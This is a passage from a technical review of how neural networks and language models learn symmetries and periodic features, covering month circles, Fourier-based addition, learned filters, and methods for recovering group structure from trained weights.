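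The ripples help distinguish nearby years. With only the slowest waves, 1950 and 1951 have almost the same coordinates. Karkada and colleagues fitted a linear formula that estimates the year from the word vector. As they included more waves, the formula's error on the years used for fitting fell at about the predicted rate.

### Tests on word vectors and language models

Karkada and colleagues computed vectors for the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia. The months formed a circle and the years a rippled curve, and both showed the waves the theory predicted. "May" was out of place because it is also a verb, so they left it out when computing the circle's plane. The curve of years had kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia discusses so often that shifting the years changes the statistics. The theory got the relative sizes of the waves right but usually missed their absolute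 size, because it ignores the real matrix's negative eigenvalues.

They then examined Gemma 2 2B, a two-billion-parameter language model, using prompts such as "The month of the year is" followed by a month. Its internal activity formed the same circle for the months and a similar curve for the years. With this context, "May" moved into its proper place in the later layers. The proofs cover only word embeddings. The match is good evidence that the text's statistics also shape larger models, but it does not show that those models' training follows the same equations.

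Gemma's *tokeniser*, the program that cuts text into the pieces a model reads, also affected the model's activity. It splits years into single digits, and the activity was similar for years with the same final digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935. When the researchers looked for a map of the 48 contiguous US states, the strongest pattern in Gemma separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the others. The next patterns varied gradually across the country, as the theory predicts if the co-occurrence of two states depends on the distance between them.

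### Erasing the months' co-occurrences

If the circle came only from months appearing near each other, erasing those co-occurrences should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues describe their test as removing all sentences in which two months appear together. They actually edited the co-occurrence matrix rather than the text, setting all 144 entries for pairs of months to zero, the value for unrelated words. They then recomputed the vectors with 1,000 dimensions.

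The months still formed a circle in the right order (again leaving out "May"). The dot products between the new vectors were even close to the entries the researchers had erased.

The explanation is that many other words depend on the season. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. In a simple model of this, each word i has a favourite time of year $t_i$, and its probability at time t is

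$$P(i\mid t)=P(i)\,\big(1+g(t-t_i)\big)$$

where g is highest at zero. If the season is the only link between two words, how much more often than chance they appear together depends only on $t_i-t_j$. The matrix for all the seasonal words is therefore circulant, and its main eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of such words. With 1,000 seasonal words spread evenly over the year, the block for the twelve months contributes only about 1.2% of the main wave's eigenvalue. Erasing the block hardly changes the wave, and the months keep their places because of the company they keep with the other words.

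Vectors with 1,000 dimensions cannot fit every entry for 25,000 words, so they capture patterns that many words share and do not reflect a change to 144 entries.

Karkada and colleagues checked this explanation with a much smaller matrix that contained only the months and ten seasonal words. The months still formed a circle, even though the entries for pairs of months were zero. When the researchers replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen", the months had no clear order. This kind of imprint does not depend on any small set of sentences, so removing the most obvious ones from the training data would probably not prevent it.

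### Periodic features for ordinary numbers

Language models also have periodic features for numbers. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues studied GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, after training it further on sums of numbers up to 260. Its number embeddings had strong Fourier components with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

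The last digit of a sum wraps around even though the sum itself does not, so adding 10 to either number leaves the last digit unchanged. For 15 + 93, slow waves in the model's output favour numbers near 108, while fast waves favour even numbers and numbers ending in 8. If the last digit is known, an estimate within four of the right answer is enough to identify the sum.

To test this division of labour, Zhou and colleagues filtered waves out of different parts of the model:

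| Removed | Accuracy | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.74% | |
| Slow waves from the feed-forward layers | 35.89% | off by 10, 50 or 100 |
| Fast waves from the attention layers | 78.36% | off by less than 6 |

The periodic features came from the earlier training on text. The same architecture trained only on sums reached 94.44% accuracy, had no such features and was often off by one. A smaller version, GPT-2-small, reached 53.95% when trained from scratch. It reached 100% in all five runs when it used the pre-trained model's number embeddings, which were held fixed, and all its other weights started out random.

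Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three larger models without training them further. They described each model's activity for a number *a* with nine quantities: *a* itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this shape a helix because it combines a line with circles.

To test whether a model uses the helix, they gave it a sum, replaced its activity for the first number with the helix version of a different number, and measured how much the logit of the new answer rose. In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, the logit rose by at most 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the complete activity for the new number. Using nine directions chosen only for how much the activity varied along them gave 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect.

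The helix did less well on integer division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, where it had a smaller effect than the nine directions of greatest variation. The models therefore probably represent numbers in other ways as well. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models add with the clock algorithm, because the activity just before the answer fits a helix for a + b. The fit is good evidence that the models represent the sum as a helix, but weaker evidence that they compute it with the clock algorithm, since a pizza network would also end up with waves in a + b.

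### Adding months without the circle of months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. A language model that represents the months as a circle might be expected to turn halfway around it instead.

The main evidence comes from copying activity between prompts. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activity from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Such transfers worked about as often as the model answers month questions correctly without intervention. Copying activity from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. Transfers into sums produced the predicted number over 60% of the time and never produced a month.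 The model distinguished 3 from 15, which a calculation on a circle of twelve would treat as the same.

The circle of months was present where the model read the month's name. Where the model produced its answer, a circle appeared only in layers 22 to 25, although the model had already combined the two inputs in layer 18. The waves in layer 18 had periods such as 2, 5 and 10, as in ordinary addition, rather than 12.

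Feucht and colleagues traced this step to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the feed-forward layer. Each becomes active at regular intervals as the sum increases, and neurons with the same period jointly produce a vector whose angle encodes the sum. Switching off the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The model used the same neurons for weekdays and hours.

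This also explains some of the model's mistakes. When the model gave the wrong month for a question such as "twenty months after October", the transferred activity still produced the correct sum, 30, in 63% of the interventions. The model had therefore often added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month. The study covers only one model and only forward steps in time, and it does not establish how the conversion works.

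### Text, tokeniser or arithmetic?

The periods 2, 5 and 10 could come from how people write numbers, from how the tokeniser splits them, or from what addition requires. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by training 300-million-parameter models and changing one factor at a time.

They began by distinguishing between a wave in the embeddings and a usable code for the remainder. Suppose each number from 0 to 999 has a single coordinate,

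$$e(n)=(\text{last digit of }n)+B\cdot(\text{the number formed by the other digits})$$

With B = 0.001, 37 is at 7.003 and 47 is at 7.004, so numbers with the same last digit form tight clusters. With B = 100, 37 is at 307, 38 at 308 and 47 at 407, so the last digits cycle from 0 to 9 repeatedly along the line. The waves that repeat every ten numbers are equally strong for both values of B. But a linear classifier can divide the line into at most ten intervals, which limits its accuracy to 10.9% when B = 100, hardly better than guessing.

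Even a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text has strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10, presumably because people favour round numbers. Every model that Fu and colleagues trained on text had these waves too. How well a linear classifier could read the last digit from a transformer's embeddings depended on what they had done to the text:

| Change to the training text | Score (0 = guessing, 100 = perfect) |
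|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| Context of only 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Only one number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Context of only two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers exchanged for sequences from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number drawn at random with its usual frequency | about 0 |

Frequencies alone therefore produce the waves, but the usable code comes from the words and other numbers nearby. The architecture also matters. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, had stronger waves with period 10 than the transformer but scored no better than guessing. Adding skip connections raised its score to 39.

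Fu and colleagues mention the transformer that adds modulo 113 as a case where researchers inferred modular structure from Fourier waves. But Nanda and colleagues also supported that inference by removing individual frequencies and measuring how much the loss rose.

To isolate arithmetic, Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition. When the numbers had up to nine digits and were split into three-digit tokens, the embeddings encoded remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When sums went up to 999 and each number was a single token, the scores for these remainders stayed near zero and the waves in the embeddings differed between runs.

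The reason is that splitting numbers creates a modular task. The last token of 1,700 + 2,600 is 300, because 700 + 600 wraps around at 1,000, which would not happen without the split. A further experiment changed only the tokeniser and kept the same task of adding numbers of up to six digits. The waves and the code appeared with three-digit tokens, but neither appeared when each token held a whole number. This also fits the earlier result of Zhou and colleagues, whose model trained from scratch received every number as a single token and acquired no periodic features.

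The base of the number system determined which remainders the models encoded. Training on sums in base 15 gave a nearly perfect code for remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15, while training in base 16 gave none. Fu and colleagues connect this with the Chinese remainder theorem, since 10 and 15 are products of different primes and 16 is not. That explanation is incomplete, because even and odd numbers still form cosets modulo 16, which a network could have used.

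Training on text and training on arithmetic can each produce the same features, and the features learned from text help with arithmetic later. When the researchers trained two of their text models further on sums, the one first trained on unaltered text learned faster than the one first trained on random numbers. But the decimal system does not explain everything in large models. A linear classifier for remainders after division by 7 scored 84.4 on DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, but no better than guessing on GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B.

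### Local filters from shifted images

Convolutional networks apply the same small filter at every position in an image, which builds in shift symmetry. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) asked in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* whether a fully connected network, in which every neuron has a separate weight for every pixel, could learn such filters from data.

A network with 100 hidden neurons learned to distinguish two classes of random 28×28-pixel pictures with over 98% accuracy. Within each class, every position had the same statistics. In one class, the brightness varied over short distances, and in the other, over distances twice as long. About half of the neurons had large weights only in a small patch of the picture, and the weights of the others formed wave patterns across the whole picture.

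To measure how local a filter is, Ingrosso and Goldt used the ratio

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\big(\sum_i w_i^2\big)^2}$$

which is 1 if a single pixel has all the weight and 1/784 if all 784 weights are equal. It rose during training for the local filters and stayed low for the waves.

The local filters had roughly the same shape in different places. In a one-dimensional version with 100 positions and 301 neurons, they covered the whole input and resembled the filters of a convolutional network trained on the same task. A shift changes each filter but leaves the set of filters approximately unchanged, much as swapping the inputs exchanged the two neurons in the first XOR network.

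Shift symmetry alone does not produce local filters. Ingrosso and Goldt also trained the network on pictures drawn from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, with the same correlations between pixels but no sharp edges. All the neurons learned waves, like those in shift-symmetric linear problems.

In a follow-up, Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, derived an equation for the weights w of a single ReLU neuron early in training:

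$$\frac{2}{\tau}\frac{dw}{dt}=\varphi\!\left(\frac{\Sigma_1w}{\sqrt{w^{T}\Sigma_1w}}\right)-(\Sigma_0+\Sigma_1)\,w$$

Here Σ₀ and Σ₁ contain the covariances between pixels in the two classes, and τ sets the time scale. If each pixel has variance 1, the argument of φ is the correlation between that pixel and the neuron's total input. The function φ depends on the distribution of a single pixel's brightness.

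For a bell-shaped distribution, φ(a) is about 0.80a, so the right-hand side only rescales each wave, without mixing frequencies. If every pixel is either −1 or 1, φ(0.5) is 0.44 and φ(0.9) is 0.96, compared with 0.40 and 0.72 for the bell curve. Pixels that already correlate strongly with the neuron's input then gain more than proportionally, so a small bump in the weights can outgrow everything else.

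Lufkin and colleagues also predicted that local filters will not form on data with an elliptical distribution, and simulations with many neurons matched this prediction. In such a distribution, equally likely pictures lie on ellipsoids, as they do for a bell curve, even if extreme values are far more common. A departure from the bell curve is therefore not enough to produce local filters, and the kind of departure matters.

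All these pictures are synthetic. Ingrosso and Goldt note that in earlier work on image classification, fully connected networks developed convolutional structure only with specially designed penalties.

### Rotated copies of feature detectors

Convolution builds in shift symmetry but not rotation symmetry, so any rotational structure in an ordinary image classifier has to come from training. Olah and colleagues found such structure in 2020. In *LieGG*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues summarise that result as showing that a network trained on the photo collection ImageNet learned symmetries of rotation, hue and scale.

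This kind of symmetry appears in the weights as families of neurons that detect the same feature at different angles. Each neuron's filter is roughly a rotated copy of the others in its family. Rotating the image by one step moves the activity from one neuron in the family to the next, so the layer is approximately equivariant to rotation.

A network can learn mirrored or rotated copies of a feature without its output having the same symmetry. Later layers can treat the copies differently, which is useful for photographs because skies are usually at the top. The theorem of Shahverdi and colleagues explains such copies only when the output has the symmetry too, so it doesn't account for them in an ordinary classifier. A simpler explanation is that edges and curves occur at many angles even in upright photographs, which gives small features a symmetry that whole scenes lack.

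### Measuring a learned symmetry

Researchers can also measure a symmetry directly in a network's output. Moskalev and colleagues describe a 2022 method by Gruver and colleagues that uses the *Lie derivative*, the rate at which the output departs from perfect equivariance as a transformation of the input begins. When the output should be invariant, this is the output's rate of change. For example, rotating the point (x, y) about the origin changes x at the rate −y and y at the rate x. The function x² + y² changes at the rate −2xy + 2xy = 0, while x² + 1.1y² changes at the rate 0.2xy, so it is not quite invariant.

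Moskalev and colleagues applied a related measurement to networks that classify handwritten digits rotated by various angles. They compared a two-layer network with a six-layer network that had four times as many parameters. Both had become only partly invariant to small rotations. In the two-layer network, the change to the digits that affected the output least combined rotation with stretching and slanting. In a separate experiment with an exactly symmetric function, training on more examples made the network closer to invariant.

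A derivative describes only the effect of small changes to the pictures used for the measurement. A network can pass this test and still fail on a picture rotated by 90 degrees, or on one from a class that appeared in only one orientation during training.

### Classes seen in few orientations

People who have seen many objects from all sides can usually recognise a new object when it is turned. A network without a built-in symmetry may not generalise in this way. Perin and Deny describe such failures for classes that networks saw in only a few orientations.

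An eight-pixel example shows how this can happen. The pixels form two rows of four, and a shift moves both rows together, with the last column wrapping around to the first. Pictures of class A have one lit pixel in the top row, and pictures of class B have one in the bottom row. The training set includes all four class A pictures but only one class B picture, the one with its lit pixel in the first column.

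Suppose a test image has the third pixel in the bottom row lit. In a fully connected network, the weights from a pixel that was never lit in training receive no gradient from the training examples, so they keep their random starting values or shrink to zero under weight decay. The network has learned that class A can appear anywhere, but this has no effect on those weights. A convolutional network that adds up its responses over all positions would classify this image correctly, because it applies what it learned at the first position to the third.

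Real pictures share many pixels, so a rotated picture usually activates weights that training has changed. The network can still misclassify it if it resembles training examples of another class more than upright examples of its own. The theorems on ensembles do not help here, since they require the training set to include every transformed copy of every example.

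## Recovering an unknown symmetry from trained weights

Finding irreps in a network's weights with a Fourier transform requires already knowing the group. For some networks, though, one can reconstruct an unknown group's complete multiplication table from the weights.

### Why an invariant neuron has Fourier weights

*Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) proves the theorem that makes it possible to recover an unknown symmetry from trained weights. If a network meets certain conditions and its output is invariant to a finite group, then each neuron's weights are an irreducible representation (irrep) of that group, up to a constant factor. If the weights of different neurons are also perpendicular and suitably scaled, the network contains every irrep, and its weight matrix is the group's complete Fourier transform.

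For a dial with three positions, an input consists of three numbers x₀, x₁ and x₂, one for each position, and the group shifts them around the dial. A neuron has complex weights w₀, w₁ and w₂, and its output depends on the absolute value of w₀x₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Shifting the input has the same effect on this sum as shifting the weights in the opposite direction. So if shifting the input never changes the output, the shifted weights compute the same function as the original ones.

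Under the main condition, which Marchetti and colleagues call *unitary symmetries*, two sets of weights that have the same length and compute the same function can differ only by a factor u of absolute value 1 for each neuron. A shift by one place thus multiplies all three weights by u. Three shifts restore the original weights, so u³ = 1, and u is either 1 or a rotation by 120 or 240 degrees. The weights therefore form a wave with a single frequency.

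For any commutative group, the factors for g and h multiply to give the factor for g∘h, so they form an irreducible representation (irrep) of size one. For other groups, each weight is a matrix, and the factors are unitary matrices, the complex counterparts of rotations and reflections. For these groups, the theorem also requires that a neuron's weights span the space of all matrices of their size.

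Complex weights are essential to this argument. A real neuron of this kind on the three-position dial would need three equal weights, because the only real numbers of absolute value 1 are 1 and −1, and −1 cubed is not 1. A complex neuron has more freedom because it combines two real ones. For real inputs, its squared absolute value is the square of a cosine-weighted sum plus the square of a sine-weighted sum, and only the total is invariant.

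The condition of unitary symmetries resembles the identifiability that Shahverdi and colleagues assumed, but it doesn't allow neurons to be swapped. Many single neurons satisfy it, including one that applies a sigmoid to the absolute value of its total input. For deeper networks, Marchetti and colleagues proved a version that covers only the first layer, whose weights must be complex and perpendicular. When the first layer's activity is close to its value for a zero input, the later layers must also combine its neurons with different non-zero coefficients. Equal coefficients would let a symmetry swap two neurons, as in the first XOR network. Whether attention layers fit the theory is still unknown.

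### Reading off the multiplication table

For clock addition with three elements, let ω be the complex number for a turn of 120 degrees, so that ω³ = 1. A network with the full Fourier transform has these weights:

| | Element 0 | Element 1 | Element 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron with frequency 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron with frequency 1 | 1 | ω | ω² |
| Neuron with frequency 2 | 1 | ω² | ω |

Each column is the weight vector W(g) of one element. To combine g and h, one multiplies their vectors entry by entry and looks for the nearest column:

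$$g\circ h=\underset{l}{\arg\min}\ \big\|W(g)\odot W(h)-W(l)\big\|$$

For 1 + 2, the product is (1, ω·ω², ω²·ω) = (1, 1, 1). This is exactly W(0), so the distance is 0 and the sum is 0. The distance to W(1) is

$$\sqrt{|1-1|^2+|1-\omega|^2+|1-\omega^2|^2}=\sqrt{0+3+3}=\sqrt6\approx2.45$$

and the distance to W(2) is the same. For 1 + 1, the product is (1, ω², ω⁴) = (1, ω², ω), which is W(2). For a group with |G| elements, the right match always has distance 0 and every other candidate has distance √(2|G|).

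The rule assumes that the identity's vector consists of ones (or of identity matrices, if the group is not commutative). Marchetti and colleagues fixed one arbitrarily chosen column to these values. The choice of column doesn't matter, because a different choice gives the same group with its elements renamed.

Because the wrong candidates are so far away, the weights don't have to be exact. In the three-element example, the rule works whenever each vector is within 0.35 of its ideal value, about a fifth of its length. Marchetti and colleagues proved a general version for networks that are only approximately invariant and whose weights are only approximately perpendicular.

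The margin is smaller if some irreps are missing. On a twelve-hour clock, the vectors for different hours are 4.90 apart when all twelve frequencies are present, but those for neighbouring hours are only 0.52 apart with frequency 1 alone. This matters for ordinary networks trained to combine group elements, which also learn irreps but often use only a few.

### Tests on three small groups

Marchetti and colleagues tested the rule on addition modulo 6 (C₆), the eight ways of flipping three switches (C₂×C₂×C₂) and the six symmetries of a triangle (D₃). They trained the network on pairs of random signals in which an unknown group element had turned one signal into the other. The loss penalised any difference between the network's outputs for the two signals. A second term pushed the weights towards being perpendicular. Without it, the network could have become invariant by setting nearly all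 its weights to zero.

The rule recovered the correct table for all three groups, up to a renaming of the elements. The researchers then added random noise to one signal in each pair and repeated the training 20 times at each noise level. Most runs still recovered the correct table with noise of up to about 0.5 standard deviations, but beyond a critical level the success rate dropped sharply to zero.

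This network was built and trained to be invariant, with complex weights, a loss that directly rewarded invariance, and weight matrices that matched the sizes of the group's irreps. For six elements, those sizes are enough to identify the group, since only two groups have six elements and only D₃ has an irrep of size two. The test with three switches is harder. Three different commutative groups have eight elements, and all their irreps have size one, so the network had to learn from the data which of the three groups was correct.

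### Generators of continuous symmetries

A multiplication table can't describe rotations by arbitrary angles, because there are infinitely many of them. Moskalev and colleagues instead recover a *generator*, a matrix h that describes how a continuous transformation begins. A small step moves a point x to x + t·hx, and repeating such steps gives the whole family of transformations. Their method, LieGG, looks for matrices h for which these steps leave a trained network's output F unchanged:

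$$\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,h_{ij}\,x_j=0\quad\text{at every data point } x$$

Each data point gives one linear equation for the entries of h. Suppose the data lie on a circle and the network has learned F = x₁² + x₂² − 1. The point (1, 0) gives h₁₁ = 0, and (0, 1) gives h₂₂ = 0. The point halfway between them on the circle then gives h₁₂ + h₂₁ = 0. The only solutions are multiples of

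$$h=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

which generates the rotations of the plane.

A trained network rarely satisfies all the equations exactly, so LieGG stacks them into one matrix and uses a singular value decomposition to find the h that comes closest to satisfying them. The smallest singular value measures how far the network is from being invariant. Moskalev and colleagues tried this on an ordinary network that had learned a function of two five-dimensional vectors, which stays the same when both vectors rotate together. The matrices with singular values near zero were generators of those rotations, although the researchers had not specified rotations in advance.

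For pictures, LieGG searches only 2×2 matrices acting on the picture plane, so it can find rotation, scaling, stretching and slanting but not a change of colour. It also can't find a mirror reflection or a shuffle of five objects, because neither can be reached through a series of small steps. It needs examples as well as weights, since its equations describe the network's response at particular data points.

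### Architectures that learn a group

Ordinary networks trained on transformed copies of their data learn only approximate symmetries, without exact weight sharing, as Huh notes in *Open Problem* (2026). Some researchers therefore design networks in which a group can appear explicitly in the weights.

In a network with built-in rotation symmetry, one filter supplies the weights for all its rotated copies. A quarter turn only rearranges the filter's pixels, so a permutation matrix can describe it. In *Learning symmetries via weight-sharing with doubly stochastic tensors*, van der Linden, García-Castellanos and colleagues (2024) train a network to learn the matrices that transform its filters, along with the filters themselves. Each matrix has entries between 0 and 1, and every row and column adds up to 1, so the matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices.

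With handwritten digits rotated by arbitrary angles, the first layer learned matrices that closely resembled the four quarter turns. The researchers had fixed the number of matrices at four and set one of them to the identity, so this layer could not have revealed a finer set of rotations. Learning the symmetry did not improve accuracy on these digits, but it avoided the cost of building in the wrong one:

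| Network | Rotated digits | Rescaled digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional | 98.5% | 99.3% |
| Quarter turns built in | 99.0% | 97.5% |
| Learned sharing | 97.6–98.0% | 99.2–99.3% |

The learned matrices need not form a group. Van der Linden and colleagues note that the patterns may not always be interpretable in terms of groups, and that the matrices in later layers sometimes differed little from one another.

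HyperCube, a model that Huh (2025) introduced in *Discovering Group Structures via Unitary Representation Learning*, fills in missing entries of a multiplication table. For a table with n symbols, it stores three n×n matrices for each symbol, one for each role the symbol can play, and scores the statement a∘b = c by

$$T_{abc}=\frac1n\,\mathrm{tr}(A_aB_bC_c)$$

Instead of using weight decay, training penalises the sensitivity of these scores to small changes in the matrices. Huh trained the model on 60% of the table for the shuffles of three objects. The model first memorised the known entries, then, after about 200 steps, reorganised its matrices and filled in the rest correctly. After a change of coordinates, the three sets of matrices were the same group representation, with inverses in the output set. This representation contained the trivial and sign irreps once each and the two-dimensional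 irrep twice. With ordinary weight decay, the model also filled in the missing entries of this table correctly, though with some remaining error, but its accuracy on modular addition reached only about 60%.

Huh, Horesh and Jeong (2025), in *Functional Compression as Occam's Razor*, proved why the penalty favours groups. In a simpler case with numbers instead of matrices, where xyz = 1, the penalty is (xy)² + (yz)² + (zx)². The product of these three terms is (xyz)⁴ = 1, so their sum is at least 3, and it equals 3 only if x, y and z all have absolute value 1. With matrices, the minimum is 3 for each of the n² entries of the table, or 108 for six symbols. The penalty reaches this minimum only if the matrices are unitary and A_aB_b is the inverse of the output matrix for a∘b. The associativity of matrix multiplication then carries over to the table.

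For tables in which no answer repeats within a row or column, the model can reach the minimum only if independently renaming the rows, columns and answers can turn the table into a group table. Subtraction modulo n therefore reaches it too, because it is addition with renamed inputs. Huh and colleagues checked the main theorems in the proof language Lean. The proof concerns the best possible weights for a completely known table. Huh posed the problem of proving that about n log n known entries are enough to recover the rest in 2026, and it remains open.

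HyperCube is a good tool for finding a group in incomplete data, but we can infer little about ordinary networks from its results because it multiplies matrices by design. For ordinary networks, researchers had to study the weights to find out whether the networks did anything similar.

### Reading a symmetry from internal activity

*Detecting Symmetries with Neural Networks* (2020) uses a network trained to classify points by a function's value. Points related by a symmetry form clusters in the network's embedding layer, and the method uses these clusters to construct the symmetry's generators. The points did not cluster in the same way when the network predicted the function's value directly.

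In *Symmetry meets AI*, Barenboim, Hirn and Sanz (2021) used contour maps of functions of two variables, each belonging to one of five classes: rotation, reflection, continuous shifts, repeated shifts or no symmetry. For each map, they trained a 20-layer network to decide whether a given point was on a contour line. They then reduced the activity of its last hidden layer to two dimensions and plotted it as a picture. Finally, they trained a second network to recognise the symmetry from these pictures.

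The researchers could not tell the classes apart by eye, because pictures from two training runs on the same map seemed to differ as much as pictures from maps with different symmetries. But an image classifier trained on 1,240 such pictures identified the right class 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among five equally common classes. Accuracy fell to about 60% both when the original networks had trained for a third as long and when they had trained until they made almost no mistakes. Barenboim and colleagues suggest that the networks that made almost no mistakes had fitted individual pixels instead of using the symmetry.

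A classifier of this kind can only choose from the symmetries in its training set. It also does not show how the network uses the symmetry, unlike a recovered multiplication table, which one can check entry by entry.

Researchers can also test for particular properties of a group without recovering the whole group. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) examined networks trained to predict group operations and found evidence that the networks' internal activity can capture abstract properties. They tested for the identity element, commutativity and subgroups.

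### Symmetries that the input encoding hides

A network can learn a symmetry that does not show up in its weights. In *Observable- and Positional-Encoding-Dependent Symmetry Readout from Neural Network Weights*, Chiba, Sugiyama and Uranishi (2026) trained networks to calculate the distance from any point in the plane to the edge of a shape. As is common for such tasks, each network received the point's coordinates as a list of sines and cosines, called a positional encoding.

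The weights can show a rotation only if the encoding can express it, meaning that a fixed matrix turns the encoding of every point into the encoding of the rotated point. Suppose the encoding consists of waves along the two coordinate axes, such as sin(πx) and sin(πy). A quarter turn moves (x, y) to (−y, x), so sin(πx) becomes −sin(πy), which a matrix can produce by flipping the sign of a wave already in the encoding. A 120-degree turn replaces x with a mixture of x and y. The sine of this mixture is not a weighted sum of waves in x alone and waves in y alone, so no matrix can express the turn.

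Chiba and colleagues summarise this as a hierarchy:

$$G_{\text{obs}}\subseteq G_{\text{lift}}\cap G_{\text{true}}$$

Here G_true contains the symmetries of the shape, G_lift contains the transformations that the encoding can express, and G_obs contains the symmetries visible in the weights. The formula assumes that the network has learned the shape accurately and that the quantity computed from the weights never indicates a symmetry that the network's function lacks.

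In the experiments, this quantity was WᵀW, where W is the first layer's weight matrix. It stays the same when the neurons are renumbered. The score is the relative change in WᵀW when the matrix for a rotation acts on it, so 0 means perfect symmetry. Chiba and colleagues compared the two-axis encoding, which can express all eight symmetries of a square (D₄), with one whose waves run along three axes 120 degrees apart. The three-axis encoding can express the twelve symmetries of a hexagon (D₆, which includes the six symmetries of an equilateral triangle, D₃) but not a quarter turn.

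| Shape and rotation | Two axes | Three axes |
|---|---|---|
| Square (D₄), 90° | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| Triangle (D₃), 120° | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Hexagon (D₆), 60° | 0.71 | 0.33 |

Each score is an average over five training runs. When the encoding used waves in random directions, the weights mainly showed symmetry under a half turn, the only rotation this encoding can express exactly.

The pattern matches the hierarchy, but even the best scores are well above 0.05, the threshold below which the researchers count a symmetry as detected. When the encoding could not express a rotation, they used the closest matrix they could find, so a score like 0.94 partly reflects how poorly that matrix matches the rotation. The first part of the hierarchy is also true by definition, because G_obs includes only transformations that the encoding can express.

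The weights may not reveal a symmetry even if the input encoding can express it. If a network receives x and y directly, the encoding can express every rotation, but Chiba and colleagues could not reliably use the weights to tell the shapes' symmetry groups apart. One reason is that WᵀW is a 2×2 matrix in this case. If a quarter turn leaves WᵀW unchanged, then WᵀW is a multiple of the identity, so every other rotation leaves it unchanged too, and it cannot be used to tell a square from a circle.

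In each of these cases, the network may still have learned the symmetry even though WᵀW has no imprint of it. Anyone who has the weights and the encoding can check by running the network on a set of points and on rotated copies of them, then comparing the outputs.

### A circle in an unfamiliar order

The order of the labels can hide a symmetry too. Just as multiplication modulo 5 is addition modulo 4 with relabelled numbers, multiplication modulo 7 is addition modulo 6. Each number's new label is its exponent as a power of 3, which puts the numbers in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. A neuron could therefore have a weight of cos(60° × exponent) for each number:

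| Order | Weights |
|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 | 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −1 |

The weights form a single wave in the upper row but mostly alternate between positive and negative in the lower row. A Fourier transform in the lower row's order assigns 89% of their squared length to the alternating frequency, as if the neuron separated odd numbers from even ones. The only other number whose powers include all six is 5, which gives the same circle in the opposite direction.

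The recovery rule of Marchetti and colleagues doesn't have this problem because it never uses the order of the labels. On the circle, 3 is at 60 degrees and 5 is at 300. Multiplying their complex weights adds the angles to give 360 degrees, which is the position of 1. This is the correct product, since 3 × 5 = 15, which is 1 modulo 7.

Continuous symmetries can be hidden in a similar way. A vector field with rotation symmetry may look irregular in distorted coordinates. *Machine-learning hidden symmetries* (2021) presents a method that searches for coordinates that reveal the symmetry. A search that can try more rearrangements is more likely to find a pattern by chance.

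### Controls

Most of these methods return a result even when there is no symmetry to find. The recovery rule always finds a nearest vector, and LieGG always finds a smallest singular value. For three elements, once the identity is fixed, the rule has to determine only three sums (1 + 1, 1 + 2 and 2 + 2), each with three possible answers, so random matches would give the right table once in 27 tries. With six elements and weights that are single numbers, there are 15 sums and about 4.7 × 10¹¹ possible tables. Only 60 of these are clock addition under some renaming, so a correct table is very unlikely to be luck.

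Testing untrained networks helps separate the symmetry that comes from the architecture from the symmetry that is learned. Moskalev and colleagues applied LieGG to an untrained network with built-in rotation symmetry, and it found the symmetry perfectly. In the experiments of Chiba and colleagues, randomly initialised networks showed no symmetry, but training lowered the scores mainly for transformations that were true symmetries of the shape. It would be useful to know how well Barenboim and colleagues' classifier does on untrained networks, whose activity also depends on the points they receive.

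Training on shuffled labels removes the task's rule but keeps the architecture, the inputs and the frequency of each answer. Regularities that remain, such as the blocks of identical neurons that weight decay can produce, do not come from the rule. Each example's label has to be shuffled separately, because swapping all the 3s and 5s among the answers would leave the table's structure unchanged, and HyperCube could reach the same minimum. A check that needs less compute is to shuffle the labels only when analysing the trained network, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did when they fitted their helix to numbers in random order.

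Training from several random starts distinguishes stable features from accidental ones, such as which irreps a network uses. Chughtai and colleagues trained four networks on addition modulo 113. Each relied on three or four main frequencies, but only one frequency, 56, appeared in more than one network.

Ablation, which means removing part of a computation, tests whether the network uses the structure. In these four networks, removing the main frequencies raised the loss from less than 0.000001 to between 8.4 and 10.7, which is worse than guessing. Keeping only those frequencies left a loss of at most 0.04. Both tests are necessary. In one of their networks for addition modulo 118, removing the three main irreps raised the loss to 35, so the network depended on them, but keeping only those three left a loss of 1.01, so they were not the whole computation.

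## What symmetry can reveal about the learned objective

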